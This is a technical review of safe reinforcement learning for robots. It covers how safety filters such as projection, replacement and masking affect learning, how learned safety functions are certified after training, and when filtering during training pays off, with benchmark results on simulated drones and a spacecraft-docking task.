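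SPiDR limits the total cost, not the cost of each step, and its proof assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, they can agree and still be wrong. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle settings did not make ordinary randomisation safe. The paper recommends starting with a large penalty and lowering it during trials on the real robot, so that only the first deployment relies on simulation alone.

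### Checking a learned safety function after training

If a learned filter has no proof, engineers can try to certify it afterwards. Formal verification tries to show that a safety condition holds at every state in a region, usually by dividing the region into small cells and bounding the error within each. For the model, the result is as strong as a proof, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The grid-based proofs of Berkenkamp and colleagues reached two dimensions, and those of UAISSA reached four. Neither covers errors outside its assumptions.

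Conformal prediction gives a weaker statement but avoids the grid. Suppose a learned function predicts how close a robot will come to an obstacle. Engineers could certify it as follows:

1. They draw 99 random starting states and run the robot from each.
2. For each run, they subtract the actual closest distance from the predicted one.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.2 m.

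For a new starting state drawn in the same way, there is at least a 95% probability that the robot will stay at least as far from the obstacle as the predicted distance minus 0.2 m. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. However, the 95% is an average over starting states, so the probability could be much lower for those near the obstacle. The result also applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so each new policy during training would need new runs, which could themselves cause accidents.

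The simplest check is to count failures. If a policy has none in $N$ independent episodes, its failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests its method on a simulated drone with eight state variables, a ceiling and a limit on either side. The method starts with a small region around a hover, well inside all three limits, and a simple controller that holds the drone there. Every trained policy was safe from all 1,000 starting states, which puts each policy's failure rate below about 0.3% at the same confidence level. The method's proof makes a stronger claim, but it depends on the model.

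Counting outcomes also works for larger robots. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a filter for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The robot had to jump a 25 cm gap, land and stay safe. Over 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, the paper's filter succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives, and a real Go2 reproduced the jump. This is good evidence that the filter is better than the alternatives, but not that it is safe in every state.

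### When a statistical promise is enough

If failures do little harm, the robot can learn whether the panel will hold by stepping on it. If the panel gives way, someone resets the robot, which has now learned to avoid that panel. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend safety after convergence when early mistakes are unlikely to cause harm.

An agent can learn to act safely after only a few failures. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent learned a constraint that kept it safe in nearly all the states where safety was possible. It used 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. In *Assured RL* (2020), an agent in a grid world permanently discarded any action that had led to a violation. Its violations levelled off, while those of an ordinary learner kept rising. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and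 Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that an agent can identify every unsafe action in finite expected time if it receives a signal whenever it causes damage. These problems are small, though, compared with controlling a humanoid, which has far more ways to fail.

This reply is convincing for training in a simulator, where a failure wastes only computing time. But the final policy has to work on a real robot, and whether a statistical guarantee is enough there depends on how often the robot runs and how much harm a failure does. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a robot that runs 100 episodes a day would fail about 110 times a year. That may be acceptable if each failure is a stumble, but not if it injures someone. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 episodes without a failure, run on the real robot or in a simulator that represents its failures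 accurately.

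## What safe training costs in reward and learning speed

Engineers who know enough to guarantee safety during training still have to decide whether the guarantee is worth any loss in reward or learning speed. They could instead let the robot fail freely in a simulator and add a filter at deployment, as Wagner and colleagues recommend. The usual objection to filtering during training is that it restricts exploration and interferes with the learning algorithm.

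Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the reward an agent eventually reaches. But their theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, and it holds only if the same filter stays on after training.

### How a filter hides the slope of the reward

Suppose a robot can accelerate at anything from −3 to 3 m/s², but in its current state only values from −1 to 1 are safe. Its reward is $r=-(a-0.5)^2$, so the best acceleration is 0.5. The policy proposes 2, the filter changes this to the nearest safe value, 1, and the robot earns −0.25. Proposals of 1.5 or 3 would have earned exactly the same. If $\tilde a$ is the executed action, the slope of the reward at the proposal is

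$$\frac{dr}{da}=\frac{dr}{d\tilde a}\cdot\frac{d\tilde a}{da}=(-1)\times 0=0$$

The first factor shows that a lower acceleration would be better, but the second cancels it, so the policy has no reason to change.

Algorithms that estimate the gradient from random trials can escape if some proposals are safe. If the proposals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, 16% of them are below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one in 2,300 is.

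The algorithm also credits the proposed acceleration of 2 with a reward that the robot earned by accelerating at 1. This record is accurate while the filter is on, because proposing 2 does lead to that reward, but it becomes wrong once the filter is removed. Oh and colleagues rely on the record's accuracy with the filter on in their proof, which treats the filter as part of the environment.

The same mechanism can make a policy dependent on its filter. If the filter capped acceleration at 1 and the reward were the acceleration applied, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 would all earn 1, so the policy would never need to learn where the limit is.

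### Projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of filter. Projection picks the nearest safe action, replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback, and masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. In the example, a proposal of 2 leads to the following results:

| Filter | Executed action | Recorded reward | Slope at the proposal |
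|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Projection, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of correction | 1 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Random replacement | Anything from −1 to 1 | −0.58 on average | 0 |
| Fallback that brakes at −1 | −1 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Masking, by rescaling all proposals to the safe range | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The penalty makes the reward rise toward the safe range again. Replacement leaves the reward flat across unsafe proposals but clearly lower than for good safe ones. Random replacement also samples actions throughout the safe range, whereas projection repeatedly picks the one at the edge. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often left few safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with almost none.

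Action masking preserves the gradient, but it is hard to apply to continuous actions. The version that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which is impossible when only hard braking is safe.

Another remedy is to record the executed action instead of the proposed one, as RL-CBF does. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO, however, is on-policy and assumes that the current policy chose every recorded action. If the proposed actions have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the policy would rarely choose an action of 1, which is more than three standard deviations below the mean. If 1 is executed and the result is worse than average, the update moves the mean away from 1, further into the unsafe range.

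### The benchmark on a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on a pendulum and on a hovering drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They gave every filter the same precomputed safe set and trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each, and no filtered agent violated the constraints.

The table shows the drone's reward after training (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. TD3 and SAC are off-policy. The discrete version of PPO chooses from a fixed list of actions.

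| Filter and recorded action | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, proposed | −0.31 / 47% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.20 / 52% |
| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 / 44% | −0.24 / 2% | −0.22 / 26% | −0.19 / 49% |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 / 68% | −0.44 / 74% | −0.21 / 28% | −0.19 / 49% |
| Random replacement, proposed | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.15 / 5% |
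| Random replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 / 10% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Random replacement, executed | −0.43 / 86% | −0.42 / 82% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Fallback, proposed | −0.27 / 27% | −0.34 / 41% | −0.26 / 5% | −0.21 / 17% |
| Fallback, proposed with penalty | −0.31 / 8% | −0.19 / 1% | −0.20 / 5% | −0.17 / 4% |
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

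Recording the executed action hurt both versions of PPO and made little difference to TD3 and SAC, as the theory predicts. Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, and a constant penalty for each correction usually helped. Masking had the best result with TD3 (−0.16) but one of the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). Many of the differences for continuous PPO were no larger than the standard deviation, which was often around 0.1.

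The filtered agents also learned as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster. However, this comparison overstates the filters' benefit, because three of the unfiltered agents had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training and had clearly not learned to hover. Discrete PPO did learn the task without a filter, with no violations in the final test, and matched the best filtered result.

### Passing the gradient through the filter

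Some algorithms calculate the gradient exactly by differentiating through the simulator, which requires a filter they can differentiate as well. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a}=\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde a}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial s'}{\partial \tilde a}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}$$

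where $s'$ is the next state. The last factor is the filter's, and differentiating through a projection doesn't stop it from being zero. With several motors, the projection removes only the part of the gradient that points towards the limit, so the policy can still learn to move along the limit but not away from it.

Walter and colleagues change either how a safety filter maps actions or which gradient it passes back. They adapt a projection and a form of masking that works with safe sets of more varied shapes. They want a filter to preserve the whole gradient and change as few actions as possible, but these aims conflict. Masking by rescaling preserves the gradient but changes actions that were already safe.

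On three control tasks, agents trained with a safety filter learned at least as efficiently as unfiltered agents and performed at least as well. The approach may be harder to use for walking robots because it relies on exact gradients, which foot impacts make unreliable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the verified safe set with a learned safety critic, so its filter is only as reliable as that critic. One version predicts the next state with a differentiable simulator and applies the critic to it, which gives accurate gradients without extra training. The other learns the danger of each action from recorded steps, so errors in the simulator's dynamics do not affect its gradient.

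### What happens when the filter comes off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested each with the filter on and off. The main task was to dock one spacecraft with another under a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.2 m/s at the dock.

The table shows PPO's results in two dimensions, averaged over ten seeds. Each filter either switches to a backup controller or makes the smallest correction needed for safety. It identifies safe states from a precomputed set or by simulating the backup controller.

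| Filter during training | Penalty for corrections | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, precomputed | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Backup, precomputed | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Backup, simulated | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Backup, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Smallest correction, precomputed | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Smallest correction, precomputed | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
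| Smallest correction, simulated | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Smallest correction, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Seven of the eight groups depended heavily on their filter. The first group still docked without its filter but broke the speed limit on about two thirds of its steps. The penalty was more effective in three dimensions, where it cut violations to between 1 and 6 per episode with three of the four filters. With the fourth filter, the agents hardly learned to dock.

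Agents trained with a filter did not always come to depend on it. On a pendulum task with a strong motor, they nearly always stayed upright without it. The exception was PPO trained on executed actions, which fell after an average of 65 of the 200 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a filter and penalising violations was the most effective option overall. In two dimensions, these agents docked in 68% to 93% of episodes, with about one violation each. But filtered agents had much less incentive to learn the speed limit, since their penalty was 0.001 per correction, while unfiltered agents lost at least 0.1 in reward for each step over the limit.

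They also recommend the precomputed backup filter for training, although it seems to have let unsafe actions through. Agents trained with it but without a penalty averaged −22.5 reward in tests with the filter on, and corrections explain only about 0.24 of that loss. The filter must therefore have allowed many steps over the limit, so the agents trained with a penalty may have learned from the larger penalty for speeding.

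The ranking also depends on judging agents with the filter off. With the filter on, agents docked in 93% to 95% of episodes if they had trained with a smallest-correction filter and a penalty, and their episodes lasted about 500 steps. Agents trained without a filter docked in 68% to 78% of episodes when given the same filters, and their episodes lasted 750 to 800 steps. These results therefore matter more than the overall ranking to an engineer who plans to keep the filter.

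### Does filtering speed up learning?

A filter can save time by preventing early failures that end an episode, as it did for Dalal and colleagues' spaceship. Oh and colleagues tested this on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car, using SAC and five seeds. One of their filters simulates each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can then stop safely. It prevented every violation. The filtered agent learned much faster than an unfiltered one and ended with a higher reward when the car had to drive quickly around a circle inside walls. The filter made little difference to learning speed in the other task, reaching a goal among pillars, probably because the shortest route was often clear.

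Oh and colleagues had first trained the fallback policy in simulation by trial and error, presumably with many failures, so these results do not show that safe training can do without a simulator. The filter can serve many tasks, but training it adds to the work required for the first one.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports a benefit from safe training, for agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers removed the safety filter and its penalty, a simulated drone strayed about three times as far by their measure and needed more frequent commands. Because they removed both at once, the filter's own contribution is unclear.

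Hamilton and colleagues are sceptical of such comparisons. When they repeated earlier studies, they found that some had given the filtered agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others had made unfiltered agents continue after a crash, so those agents also had to learn to recover. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

Filters can also add hours to training without adding steps. If ISSA had to search for a safe action on a tenth of the steps in a 10-million-step run with the four-legged Doggo, the searches alone would take more than five days. A fixed fallback takes far less time.

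### Does free exploration find better policies?

An unfiltered agent can learn from unsafe states and can reach good states that an overcautious filter would block. ISSA's filter is overcautious, but ISSA earned on average about 5% less reward than competing safe methods, a modest loss for zero violations.

A policy that explores freely during training may also fail if engineers add the filter later. A delivery robot, for example, might learn a shortcut through a forbidden area and never practise the longer route. The filter would then stop it at the edge of the area, where it could remain stuck. Walter and colleagues give this kind of failure as a reason to filter during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared training with and without the filter, in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone, and found that policies trained with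 it performed better.

A penalty for violations may be enough to prevent the problem. In the spacecraft tests, Hamilton and colleagues added a filter to agents that had trained with such a penalty but no filter. The docking rate changed by less than three percentage points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, it fell from 80% to 3% because that filter intervened at every step.

### Which applications need safe training

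Free exploration makes sense when failures in training are harmless and the simulator is accurate, as in spacecraft docking. A collision in orbit would be extremely expensive, but the equations of motion are well known, so an agent can crash in simulation as often as it needs to. Walking robots can also learn this way, but their simulators are less accurate, so a filter on the real robot is more important.

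Safe training is necessary when the agent has to learn from the real system. Krasowski and colleagues cite energy grids and robots that work with people as systems where failures could be disastrous. For such systems, a filter can also be easier to build than a good simulator. A simulator for training a robot arm to work smoothly beside a particular person would have to reproduce that person's habits, while a filter that prevents collisions may need only an upper limit on how fast the person can move.
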